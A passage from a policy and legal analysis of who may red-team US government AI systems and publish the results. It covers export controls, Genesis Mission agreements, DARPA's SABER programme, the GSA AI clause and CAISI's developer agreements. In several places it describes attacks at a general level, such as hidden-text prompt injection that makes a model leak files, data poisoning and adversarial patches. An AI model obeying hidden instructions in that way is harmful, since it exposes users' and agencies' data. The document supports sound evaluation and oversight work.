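Access through an interface should be easier still, because a tester who types prompts sees neither weights nor source code. Commerce advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown say that industry has relied widely on those opinions. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes similar advice about renting computing power. The position is now less secure because in a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, Commerce treated access to the developer's models as a controlled release. The Remote Access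 Security Act, which would give Commerce clear authority over remote access, has not become law. Foreign testers can still rely on the older advice in ordinary cases, but not if Commerce sends the developer such a letter.

Anyone may download the weights of a published open model, study them and share them with colleagues of any nationality, because published technology and software are not subject to the EAR (some encryption software is an exception). This exclusion does not cover a version that the team has retrained and kept to itself. The EAR also treats sending a manuscript or dataset to foreign reviewers as publication, if the intention is to make the material public. The defence disclosure clause would forbid sending it without approval.

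An AI safety team is most likely to encounter export controls in its evaluation data. Scores and general descriptions of a model's failures are unlikely to be controlled technology. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon needs an answer key, and the answers may be controlled. Commerce controls technology for producing certain pathogens and toxins, and the arms rules cover technical data about weapons. If an expert writes answers that go beyond what is public, the university may need a licence to show them to a foreign colleague. The same could be true of a transcript in which the model supplies steps that are not public. The rules for nuclear weapon design are stricter still, because the Atomic Energy Act treats such information as classified from the moment it exists, no matter who wrote it.

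Commerce controls technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. An exception for vulnerability disclosure lets a team report a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, including foreign ones. The exception doesn't obviously cover giving a working exploit to a foreign colleague who would use it to measure how well other models write similar code.

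### Five people under three contracts

Suppose a university team of five is testing whether a commercial model can help with cyber attacks, and a defence agency is paying. Two members are US citizens. The third is an Indian citizen with permanent residence, the fourth is British and on a work visa, and the fifth is a Chinese doctoral student. For each person and each piece of information, the university can ask these questions in order:

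1. Is the information classified? If yes, only a cleared US citizen may see it, apart from the rare limited authorisation. If no, continue.
2. Does the contract, or a marking on the document, limit who may have access? If yes, get the sponsor's approval or keep the person away from it. Continue even with approval, because it isn't an export licence.
3. Is the person a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual? If yes, no deemed-export licence is necessary. If no, continue.
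4. Is the information already public? If yes, no licence is necessary. If no, continue.
5. Did it come from the team's own fundamental research, with an intention to publish and no restrictions on publication or nationality? If yes, no licence is necessary. Unpublished material from the sponsor or the developer always fails this test.
6. Do the control lists require a licence for that person's country, or do the rules on restricted parties and uses require one? If yes, the university needs a licence or a valid exception before sharing. If no, it can share.

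Under open terms, the contracting officer has determined in writing that the work is fundamental research, and the contract has no nationality clause. All five can work on the tests, see each other's results and publish them. If the developer lends the team unpublished source code, the university has to answer the sixth question about that code for the British researcher and the Chinese student.

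The student may want to bring in a former supervisor at a Chinese university on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted organisations. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the list's licensing requirements do not apply to collaboration limited to fundamental research, but the Pentagon's April 2026 policy would still bar the award from supporting it.

Now suppose the agency supplies a CUI document about the military network where it plans to use the model. The two citizens may read it, and so may the permanent resident unless it is marked NOFORN. If the EAR covers the document, the British researcher may need no licence or may qualify for an exception, but the student is much more likely to need a licence. If the ITAR covers it, both need State Department approval, and US policy is to refuse that approval for Chinese nationals.

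The student can probably stay and continue testing the public model if the university stores the document on a separate system and the contract has no clause on foreign participants. The exclusion no longer covers his results, so someone must check the exploits he produces against the control list. Most scores and ordinary transcripts will pass that check.

Under classified terms, only the two citizens can do the work, and only once they have clearances and the university has a cleared facility. The permanent resident is excluded, as is the student.

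| Team member | Open | CUI, export-controlled | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US citizens | Full part | Full part | Full part, once cleared |
| Permanent resident | Full part | Full part, unless NOFORN or an approval clause applies | Excluded, barring a limited authorisation |
| British visa holder | Full part; check unpublished inputs | May need a licence or exception | Excluded, barring a limited authorisation |
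| Chinese doctoral student | Full part; check unpublished inputs | Public model only, unless licensed | Excluded, in practice |

A project can also become subject to export controls after it has started. An older defence clause in the University of Alabama at Birmingham collection covered contracts in which export-controlled material turned up unexpectedly. The contracting officer could add export-control terms, negotiate the removal of the controlled task, or terminate the contract. Only removing the task would let the Chinese student finish the work without a possible wait for a licence.

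## What do current government AI research agreements say?

The Genesis Mission is the US Energy Department's programme to build AI models for science, energy and national security. Its 2026 funding call offered $293 million and, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026), sought systems ready for deployment rather than exploratory research. ExecutiveGov reported that the department announced the first 278 projects in July and that companies lead 19 of them.

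An applicant that deals directly with the Department of Energy signs an other transaction agreement, using the templates in *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). The national laboratories, which contractors run for the department, received similar terms as a new clause in their operating contracts. Fermilab's *Contractor's Obligations Regarding Funding Opportunity Announcement DE-FOA-0003612 Genesis Mission* (2026) sets out its version as clause H.46, and Brookhaven has the same clause as H.52. The laboratories must include these terms in their subcontracts for the programme, so a university hired by a laboratory to red-team a Genesis model will sign a version of them.

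### Open projects

Projects that include open research use a data clause under which the university "is encouraged to publish or otherwise make publicly available" its results. The university must credit the department and print a disclaimer. It needs the department's approval for press releases but not for papers, and the department may not unreasonably withhold or delay that approval.

The university also signs a "bridge agreement" with its partner laboratory. Each side must show the other its drafts, and the other has 30 days to object in writing. The side that wants to publish must consider any objections but can still publish. On open projects, both sides also agree to release what they generate, including a model's source code and weights, under an open-source licence once it is final.

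Under an open bridge agreement, neither side may share information it considers proprietary. An evaluation team therefore can't use the agreement to get a company's confidential notes on how it trained the model. The team is free to report its findings, but it may know less about the model it is testing.

The sample agreements describe the work as "unclassified, publicly releasable research", although the department may review it for classification at any time. A researcher who thinks a result needs classifying must submit it to the department and restrict access to it while waiting for an answer. The restriction ends if the department hasn't answered within 30 days of receiving the result, or 90 days for information about nuclear material or nuclear energy. Under the defence disclosure clause, by contrast, a team that gets no answer still can't publish.

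### Protected data on proprietary projects

Other projects use a proprietary data clause, which lets the awardee mark as protected the data it prepares for training and any data it generates while creating the model. Nobody may publish marked data, or disclose it outside the government and its contractors, until the protection ends. Protection lasts up to five years from when the awardee first produced the data, unless the department authorises longer.

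The awardee, not a contracting officer, decides whether to mark this data to keep it secret, and can authorise its release in writing at any time. A company can therefore let outsiders examine its Genesis model, subject to the limits on foreign access, or refuse for five years, even though public money helped pay for the model.

Under the Department of Energy samples, some results can't be marked, including summary reports, research data that appears in publications, and "general test or performance results demonstrating technical breakthroughs, milestones or achievements". The wording of the last category favours positive results. A table showing that a model beats its predecessor would qualify, but one showing how often hidden text makes the model leak files doesn't obviously demonstrate an achievement.

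The evaluator might do better with another exception, for general data showing progress towards the department's technical targets. The template for model-building lists "robustness against adversarial attacks" as an optional requirement. If the parties keep that wording, the evaluator can argue that its overall attack success rates count as data about a target. The argument is weaker if the rates show no progress, so it would be worth adding "or failure to meet" to the exception before signing.

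An evaluator may be able to see marked data in confidence. The protective notice allows disclosure for "evaluation of work", provided the recipient keeps the data confidential and doesn't pass it on. The department probably wrote this for reviewers who check whether an awardee has earned its next payment, but the phrase seems broad enough to cover a safety test. An outside team could then study the weights and transcripts and report its findings to the department, but it couldn't publish the transcripts or send them to a second team to check.

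It is less clear whether the outside evaluator could publish its own scores. The notice protects the awardee's data, and a failure rate the evaluator calculated is arguably new information. Quoting a harmful answer would be riskier if it came from the awardee's marked transcripts. The evaluator should get written permission to publish both before starting work, because the awardee has little reason to grant it after a bad result.

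### Weights, prompts and test suites

The Fermilab clause defines "AI Artifact" broadly enough to include nearly everything a red team handles. The term covers datasets, code, models and their weights, prompts, outputs, documentation, test and evaluation suites, and model cards (summaries of a model's uses and limits) that people create, use or improve under the bridge agreement.

In the clause itself, the definition mainly obliges the partners to agree on who has rights in the artifacts. It matters much more in the data use agreement, a template that partners on proprietary projects fill in together. Under that template, whoever generates an artifact during the project may mark it as protected for five years. This covers prompts and test suites as well as training data and model data.

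The university would therefore decide whether to protect the tests it writes during the project. But the template doesn't make clear who generates a transcript when the university types the prompt and the company's model produces the answer. A red team's evidence consists largely of such transcripts.

A team that brings an existing test set to a project keeps ownership of it as "background" material but must license the other partners to use it for that project. The project may be to build a model, and training on the test questions would make later scores meaningless, so the team should rule out such training.

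The data use agreement requires the partners to red-team a model and assess its safety before release if it could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. Every released model must have a card that lists its known risks. The partners must also test for bias, robustness and security problems, using test suites they have agreed on. They provide the results "upon reasonable request", but the template doesn't specify whether anyone outside the project may request them.

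Several other terms in the template could cause trouble for an evaluator:

- The partners may publish benchmark results only after both have reviewed them.
- Nobody may upload protected data to a generative AI service without the data owner's approval. A red team that uses a commercial model to grade thousands of transcripts would need that approval first.
- No partner may make "safety-critical" claims based on the project's artifacts without validation and approvals. The aim is presumably to stop people from overselling a model, but a company could try to use the term against a team that wants to call its model unsafe.

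An evaluator outside the project may struggle to get the model. If the company deploys it, the department and the laboratory promise not to distribute non-public artifacts outside the government for two years after the project, though they may make exceptions for support contractors and laboratory operators who sign a non-disclosure agreement. If the laboratory's contractor has the deployment licence instead, the company accepts a similar limit with no end date. In both cases, an independent team has to ask the side deploying the model for access, and that side may have the most to lose from a bad result.

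Another clause in Fermilab's contract, *Intellectual and Scientific Freedom*, gives laboratory scientists a general right to publish and to join public debate. Technology-transfer agreements, including bridge agreements, can limit that right.

### Sharing with foreign testers

The proprietary clause also restricts foreign access to non-public data indefinitely, whether or not the data is marked. Without the department's written approval, the awardee may not give such data to an entity in which a government or other entity under the jurisdiction of a "Foreign Country of Concern" has ownership, an interest or control. These countries are China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus, plus any that the secretary of state or the department adds.

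The clause sets no minimum stake, so it might cover an American testing company with one small Chinese investor. The data use agreement has nearly the same term but omits the word "interest", so that company would qualify more easily.

A separate term, "U.S. First Deployment", applies to entities with ownership, interest or control from any country outside US jurisdiction, including allies. It lasts for two years from the end of the agreement, so, read literally, it wouldn't stop the awardee from sharing data while the project is under way. That can't be what the department intended, and an awardee would be unwise to rely on that reading.

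Both terms exempt a free, non-exclusive licence to the general public, such as an open-source release. The exemption in the U.S. First Deployment term covers intellectual property and non-public data, whereas the one in the countries-of-concern term mentions only intellectual property, which the clause defines as inventions, copyrights and trademarks. This difference probably matters little, because data stops being "non-public" once the awardee has distributed it to the public without restriction. The definition of non-public data also excludes data shared without restriction at a conference or public talk.

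| Who receives unmarked, non-public data | Does the awardee need the department's approval under the foreign-access terms? |
|---|---|
| Everyone, under a free public licence | No |
| An American evaluator with no foreign ownership or interest | No |
| A British evaluator | Yes, for two years after the agreement ends |
| A Chinese-owned evaluator | Yes, with no end date |

Suppose the university finds a prompt that makes a Genesis chemistry model give dangerous instructions, and it wants a British team to confirm the finding privately before anyone publishes it. If the project ended last month, the university needs the department's written approval to send the team the prompt and transcripts, but under these two terms alone, it could post the same material online without approval.

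The department restricts private transfers more than public releases because a private transfer could give a foreign competitor a head start on work that American taxpayers funded, whereas a public release gives American companies the same access as everybody else. That makes sense for a new battery design. But the terms also make it harder to have a dangerous prompt checked privately than to publish it, even though a private check is more careful.

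In practice, the university may not be able to post the material either. The data use agreement lets the partners withhold high-risk artifacts from public release, and export-control law still applies. The British team would then have to wait for the department to answer, and the clause sets no deadline.

An awardee that violates the foreign-access terms breaches the agreement. The department may then remove the protective markings from the data it has received and share that data with anyone.

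### Who may work on a Genesis project

The Fermilab clause defines "Foreign National" as "any individual other than a U.S. citizen", which includes permanent residents, although export law treats them like citizens. The clause gives this definition twice but never uses the term in a rule. The term appears elsewhere only in the definition of "Foreign Entity", which distinguishes the two terms.

The definition takes effect in the documents that the partners sign alongside H.46, which contain requirements that H.46 does not. Under the data use agreement, a foreign national's access to "controlled" AI artifacts requires "prior applicable government approvals". This requirement is in the export-control section, so "controlled" most likely means export-controlled. A permanent resident could then argue that no approval is "applicable", because she doesn't need an export licence. The bridge agreement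 also makes the work subject to DOE O 142.3B, the department's order on foreign nationals' access to its sites.

The clause's own personnel rules depend on a person's role and connections. The department reviews "covered individuals", meaning the project's leaders and any other substantial contributors it designates. They must disclose their other funding and foreign connections, and certify that they aren't in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", which Congress has defined by statute. Anyone who joins later in such a role needs the department's approval before starting work. Each year, the awardee must also send the department a list of everyone on the project.

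If the review finds a risk, the department can limit a person's access to data or remove them from the project. The awardee can't appeal the result of the review, although the sample agreements allow appeals to a senior procurement official over other matters, such as disallowed costs and termination.

The clause is stricter about organisations and work locations. Foreign entities can't receive awards or subawards without a waiver, and all work must take place in the United States unless a contracting officer agrees otherwise. An American red-teamer spending the summer in Toronto would need the officer's approval to keep testing from there.

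A university that accepts the proprietary clause's limits on publishing may also lose the export rules' fundamental-research exclusion for the results concerned.

### DARPA's red team for military AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, runs a programme with much tighter terms. In its 2025 solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, it asked for teams to attack AI-enabled ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. The targets are models that interpret sensor data, not models that generate text. Attacks can include printed patterns that fool a camera, poisoned training data, and interference with sensors.

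DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness with this formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The θ values are weights that DARPA sets for each exercise. If each weight is one third, T and C are both 0.5, and an attack leaves a drone with 80% of its normal performance, the score is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. A better attack that takes the same time and money but leaves the drone with 50% raises the score to 2, an increase of 20%. DARPA expects a 40% increase over the baseline by the ninth month of each exercise.

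A high score means an attack is quick, cheap and damaging. A paper explaining how to carry out such an attack could help an enemy disable American drones, so DARPA has a much better reason to review publications here than an agency testing an office chatbot. But DARPA also wants attacks that work against a variety of systems, and some of those might work against civilian vehicles with similar cameras and software, whose makers would need to know about the weakness.

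DARPA treats all of its SABER program as non-fundamental research. Asked in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) whether university subcontractors could do fundamental research without publication restrictions, DARPA replied that any potential publication would require review and approval. Another answer adds that this must happen before the researchers submit the paper. Neither answer mentions a deadline for the review. The requirement is hard to reconcile with the 2010 Carter memorandum's protection for campus research, though DARPA could invoke the memorandum's exception for the performance of critical military systems.

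The limits on who may take part are also strict:

- The main contractor must be a US organisation that can store information at the Secret level, with at least three US citizens in key management roles who hold Secret clearances.
- The lead researcher should be a cleared US citizen.
- Everyone at the test events needs a Secret clearance. Citizens without one may be able to do unclassified research between events.
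- Permanent residents can take part "in some capacity", but not in work that involves CUI or classified information.
- Foreign professors and students can join a university subcontract only if they count as "U.S. persons", such as permanent residents.

The rule on permanent residents is stricter than the general rules on CUI. A British or Indian student on a visa can't take part, even in the unclassified research.

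Before applying, a university would also have had trouble finding out what it could publish. The classification guide, which explains what information about SABER is classified, is CUI. According to the DARPA solicitation, only eligible organisations could receive it, and they had to send evidence of their cybersecurity rating within 19 days of the announcement.

In return, the SABER teams get access that most outside evaluators lack. DARPA plans to vary how much of a model they can see, from its full workings to almost nothing, and measure how much difference this makes. That comparison would help civilian evaluators, who often have to argue with developers about how much access a proper test needs. DARPA could probably publish a general version without describing any particular attack. The agency planned to start the 24-month programme in November 2025, so most of the results may be still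 to come.

### Mathematical guarantees for generative AI

DARPA's other main programme on testing AI, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ, 2024), is less directly tied to combat. It seeks mathematical methods for assessing what a generative model can do and guaranteeing how it will perform. One group of teams develops the theory, and another tests it at scale on research datasets. According to the summary in NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, mathematicians, statisticians and theoretical computer scientists are expected to lead the first group, and computational, cognitive and behavioural scientists to make up the second.

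This kind of work fits the 1985 directive's definition of fundamental research much better than SABER does, because mathematicians ordinarily publish their proofs. The Carter memorandum would probably protect work done on a campus, but the researchers would still need a written determination if their contract included the defence disclosure clause.

Publication also matters more to AIQ's purpose, because DARPA (2024) wants the guarantees to support safe use of generative AI in the Defense Department and in wider society. A hospital or bank could rely on such a guarantee only if outside experts could check the proof.

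## Who may test an AI system that the government has bought?

An agency that buys an AI system usually gets a version of a product that other customers also use. If the product has a safety flaw, only the vendor can fix it properly. The agency's copy may have extra training or different settings, or run on a classified network. An outside evaluator typically has no contract with the agency or the vendor, so neither has to give the evaluator access.

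An independent evaluator can still test the public version within the vendor's terms of use and publish its findings, subject to export law and classification. To test the government's version, it needs either the government or the vendor to give it access.

### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that agencies across the government use to buy commercial products. In March 2026 it drafted clause 552.239-7001 for AI purchases. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), as the clause is titled, lets the government run automated tests "at any time using its own benchmarks". The tests are run on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so the agency doesn't have to rely on scores for the public version. They can cover safety as well as bias and truthfulness, and the contractor must provide the tools to run them.

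This right belongs to the government, but the draft also lets the agency's other contractors use the system. An agency could therefore hire a university to do the testing, under whatever publication terms it puts in the university's contract. The vendor's terms of use couldn't prevent red-teaming, because the clause overrides commercial terms.

The draft guarantees only automated tests, which suit a fixed set of a thousand prompts. Good red-teamers, however, read each answer and adapt the next attack to it. An agency can probably do this kind of testing by hand under its ordinary licence to use the system. But a revision in June limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract, so an agency that wants such testing should write it into the scope of work.

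The government may give its results to the vendor but doesn't have to. The draft has no procedure for warning other customers or the public, though it doesn't stop an agency from publishing its own scores. The agency generally can't publish the vendor's confidential documents. It can ask for existing documents on known limitations, testing methods and anything else it needs to evaluate the system's risks, but this term doesn't require the vendor to run tests it hasn't done, such as tests for hidden-text attacks.

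The contract term that most limits outsiders' access covers custom models. If a vendor retrains or configures a model specially for the government, it must treat the result as the government's confidential information. The vendor also needs the contracting officer's written permission to use the custom model for anyone else's benefit, so even a vendor that welcomes outside testing can't simply lend that version to an evaluator.

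The final clause still reserves custom work for the government, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It also requires contractors to delete fine-tuned weights when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. The model may therefore no longer exist if someone wants to find out two years later why an agency's chatbot gave dangerous advice.

Under the March draft, a vendor must report security incidents within 72 hours to the contracting officer and to CISA, the federal cyber-defence agency. It must send daily updates until it has resolved the incident and keep the logs for at least 90 days. The draft takes its definition of an incident, roughly an event that endangers data or a system, from information-security law. The hidden-text flaw would count if it leaked files, but a wrong drug dose from a model probably wouldn't.

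A separate term requires notice within seven days when the vendor identifies a change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. This term wouldn't cover a fault present from the start. Neither notice goes to the hospitals and banks that use the same model.

### From draft to final clause

On 17 June 2026, GSA asked for comments on a new draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*. GSA issued the final version on 28 September as a class deviation, effective 19 October. Contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. The deviation remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation after another round of comments, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

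The table draws on two law-firm comparisons. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) covers the first two versions, and *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (Mondaq, 2026) covers the last two.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI that a contractor provides or uses | Language models that process government data | Purchases where a language model is a "material feature" and handles government data directly |
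| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but the agency must reveal its benchmarks if it penalises a vendor for bias | Keeps the right to run automated tests, including for safety |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must use US-controlled models as far as possible | Similar, with an exception for fully open models |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
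| Suspending use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |

The final clause also gives testers a partial record of what an AI agent did. A system that works through intermediate steps must summarize the steps it records, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The summary could show which document contained the hidden text, but it doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

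The new definition of "government usage context" could make vendors more cautious about publishing. It covers information that exists because the government used AI and that either reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its non-public activities. A vendor's table of failure rates by task might do either if one of the tasks were, for example, screening asylum claims.

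### The vendors' objections

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to the undisclosed benchmarks because companies can't build a product to a standard they can't see. It asked for public test suites, advance notice and a limit on how often agencies test. The request is fair for tests of political neutrality, which two agencies might define differently. Granting it would do more harm to safety tests, because a vendor that has the questions can train on them, and one that knows the date can check its settings just before the test. An agency could publish its methods and some sample questions and keep the rest secret.

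The group also complained that many contractors can't yet supply tools for automated testing. It noted that a White House procurement memo, M-25-22, tells agencies to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate. An agency could sensibly accept a vendor's results on routine matters, but it would be unwise to rely on them for a flaw that could lead the vendor to lose the contract.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) made the more practical objection that companies building products on other firms' models don't know how the developers trained or tested those models. These companies may learn that a guardrail has changed only if the developer publishes release notes. The coalition also said that the big developers don't negotiate their terms or sign statements of compliance for individual contracts.

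GSA relaxed some requirements in the final clause. Contractors must use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, and they pass duties down only to those that handle government data. An Nvidia executive had urged this limit over the summer, telling GSA that obligations should follow the data and "not the model's authorship".

Limiting the clause's duties to companies that handle government data makes sense for protecting the data but leaves a gap in safety testing. If a cloud company hosts a closed model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data and so would have no duties under the clause, although it knows more than anyone about how the model fails. The gap matters less for a model with published weights, because outsiders can download and test it.

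The Business Software Alliance warned that the duties might not pass down to subcontractors on some military orders. The Pentagon buys a lot through GSA's contracts, but once it publishes an official list of clauses, section 1824 of the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act will stop it from requiring any other clause in commercial subcontracts. The Pentagon could still put the GSA terms on that list.

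The group objected that the June draft had no exception for testing foreign models in isolation, which companies do for safety research and to compare products. The March ban on foreign AI applied to AI used "in the performance of this contract", so a company testing a Chinese model in its own lab, for its own purposes, arguably did not violate it. A red team hired under the contract to compare that model with an American one would have. The final wording probably allows the comparison, but it would be safer for the team to get the contracting officer to confirm that in writing.

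None of these terms sets a nationality rule for testers, but the clause does restrict where government data can go. Without the officer's written consent, that data generally has to stay on agreed premises or in authorised cloud services, so an agency's contractor couldn't email transcripts to a British colleague for a second opinion.

### The Pentagon's agreements with AI developers

The Pentagon made its first large agreements with frontier AI developers separately from GSA's contracts. In June 2025 it signed a prototype other transaction agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, and in July it announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Such agreements have no standard clause that determines who may test the models. Only fragments of the contracts are public.

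The most informative contract excerpts come from OpenAI, which published some of the language in a February 2026 agreement to put its models on classified networks. The department may use the models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says the models run only in the cloud, it controls the safety filters around them, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. The published terms also cite the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons and require realistic testing before the department uses AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. They don't specify who does the testing or give a role to anyone outside the company and the government.

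OpenAI's cleared staff may see failures that no outsider could, but they can't disclose classified findings. An independent team would also need clearances and the department's permission to access the system.

Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon broke down that same month. The company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about how the military could use the model, but it also showed that a developer can't tell whether a customer is respecting limits on use without seeing how the customer uses the model. On a classified network, the developer sees only what the customer allows.

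### Testing by the buyer

White House memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI is high-impact if it largely determines decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also write an impact assessment, and the March GSA draft required vendors to supply the information for it. An agency that can't examine the model directly may test it by sending queries and studying the answers. The memo doesn't require an outside evaluator, and it exempts national security systems.

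A later memo, M-26-04, tells agencies to put the administration's principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality into contracts for language models. Separate arrangements, such as those in Executive Order 14409, cover government testing of new models before release.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the main independent check on the military services' own testing. Congress created it in 1983 so that people outside the buying programmes would judge whether major weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it from 94 people to 46, saying much of its work was redundant. The services still run their own tests, but fewer people now check them while the military is buying much more AI.

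Outsiders also see less of what the office finds. Since the 2021 edition of its annual report, the office has produced a public version and a fuller one marked as CUI. A university researcher with no government purpose for reading the fuller version can't get it. She might learn that a system performed poorly but not under which conditions, which she would need to know to test a similar commercial product. Audit offices and whistleblowers sometimes reveal more.

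The fiscal 2026 defence act orders the department to write security requirements for the AI it buys. These must cover threats such as theft, insiders, tampering and data poisoning (planting bad examples in the training data). The department can base them on existing schemes such as CMMC, the cybersecurity certification that is expensive for small evaluators. The requirements apply to organisations that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. They might not apply to a team that tests a model through an interface, but they would probably apply to one that takes a copy of the weights under a defence contract.

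### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to test what they adopt. It gave officials until early October to submit standard test methods. These are to be "at appropriate classification levels", and officials will publish them only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it, and for joint red-teaming with willing companies. A reserve of AI experts from outside government could give some independent researchers access, though their role would be to support the government's work.

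The memorandum affects evaluators more through its rules for vendors. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract terms. The rule against disabling or modifying systems is meant to keep a model from behaving differently in the middle of an operation.

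But it could make disclosing a flaw more difficult. Suppose an outside team reports the hidden-text flaw to the developer, which fixes the public version within a week. If the fix counts as a material change, the military's copy stays vulnerable until an official approves it. Publishing the attack would then endanger the military, though no longer the hospitals and banks. The agency would have a good reason to ask for silence, and its own approval process would determine how long the silence lasted. The rule may also conflict with OpenAI's control of its safety filters, if updating a filter is a material change.

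NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". An agency that had ended a developer's contract could therefore keep testing the developer's model, which would help it compare the model with its replacement.

### Does a test of the commercial model carry over?

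Outsiders can rarely get access to the government's version of an AI system, so they usually have to infer its behaviour from the commercial version. How well that works depends on the components around the model. The June GSA draft defined a language-model system to include its instructions, knowledge bases, retrieval tools, guardrails and monitoring. The Business Software Alliance wanted to limit the definition to the model alone, but the broader definition is better for testing because, for example, whether hidden text can make a model leak files depends on which files it can open and where it can send them.

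Suppose an outside team tries 300 independent hidden-text attacks on the public version of a model and none works. The team can then be about 95% confident that attacks of this kind succeed less than 1% of the time, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of attempts. That figure applies only to the set-up the team tested, so if the agency then connects the model to its email, nobody can work out the new rate from the old results.

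Several changes would break the inference:

- The vendor retrains the model on agency documents. Even harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals.
- Someone changes the standing instructions or removes a filter. A weapons laboratory may need a model to answer chemistry questions that the public version refuses.
- The agency gives the model new tools or data. A chatbot that can't open files can't leak them.
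- The versions drift apart. The government's copy may be months behind while a change awaits approval. The March draft asked vendors for 30 days of overlapping access before they replaced a major version, so that agencies could test the new one.
- An integrator's product sends some requests to a different model, which the outside team never tested.
- The vendor can't monitor use as it normally does. The March draft let its staff read government data only when strictly necessary, so attacks that the company would notice on its public service could go unseen.
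- The users and tasks are different. A model that summarises contracts reliably may do badly on intercepted messages full of slang.

If the public version and the agency's version have the same weights, an attack that works on one has a decent chance of working on the other, though an extra filter might block it. The agency should assume that the attack works on both until somebody has checked. A clean result on the public version is much weaker evidence about the agency's version, because any of the changes made for the agency could introduce a new failure.

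An agency can check with fairly little effort whether its own copy is as vulnerable as the public model by running the published attacks on it, as the GSA clause allows. If 30 out of 1,000 attacks work on the public model and 120 work on the agency's, the agency's version is four times as vulnerable to those attacks. The outside team that wrote the attacks will learn the result only if the agency tells them.

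## May the government's own AI testers publish what they find?

The government's own testers can get access to a model before its release, which few outside evaluators can do. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). When Commerce renamed the centre in June 2025, the department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that could threaten national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. The priorities were cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI sometimes published this unclassified work until June 2026.

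### CAISI's agreements with developers

The office signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to major new models before and after public release, joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and feedback to the companies on making their models safer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) calls these memoranda of understanding non-binding, so a company could stop sending models if it disliked the arrangement.

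On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

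Developers give CAISI very good access to their models, frequently including versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because a model that refuses to write a cyber attack may still be able to write one, and somebody may later find a way around the refusal. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

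Much less is public about disclosure. Neither announcement mentions whether CAISI may publish its results, whether a developer can review or veto a draft, or what happens to the transcripts. NIST gave the total of 40 evaluations but didn't list the models or findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concluded that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency on testing. An agreement can leave publication out and still allow it, perhaps with the company's consent, so an outsider can't tell whether CAISI's silence about a model is a condition of access or its own choice.

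By 11 May, Commerce had removed even the May announcement from its website without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

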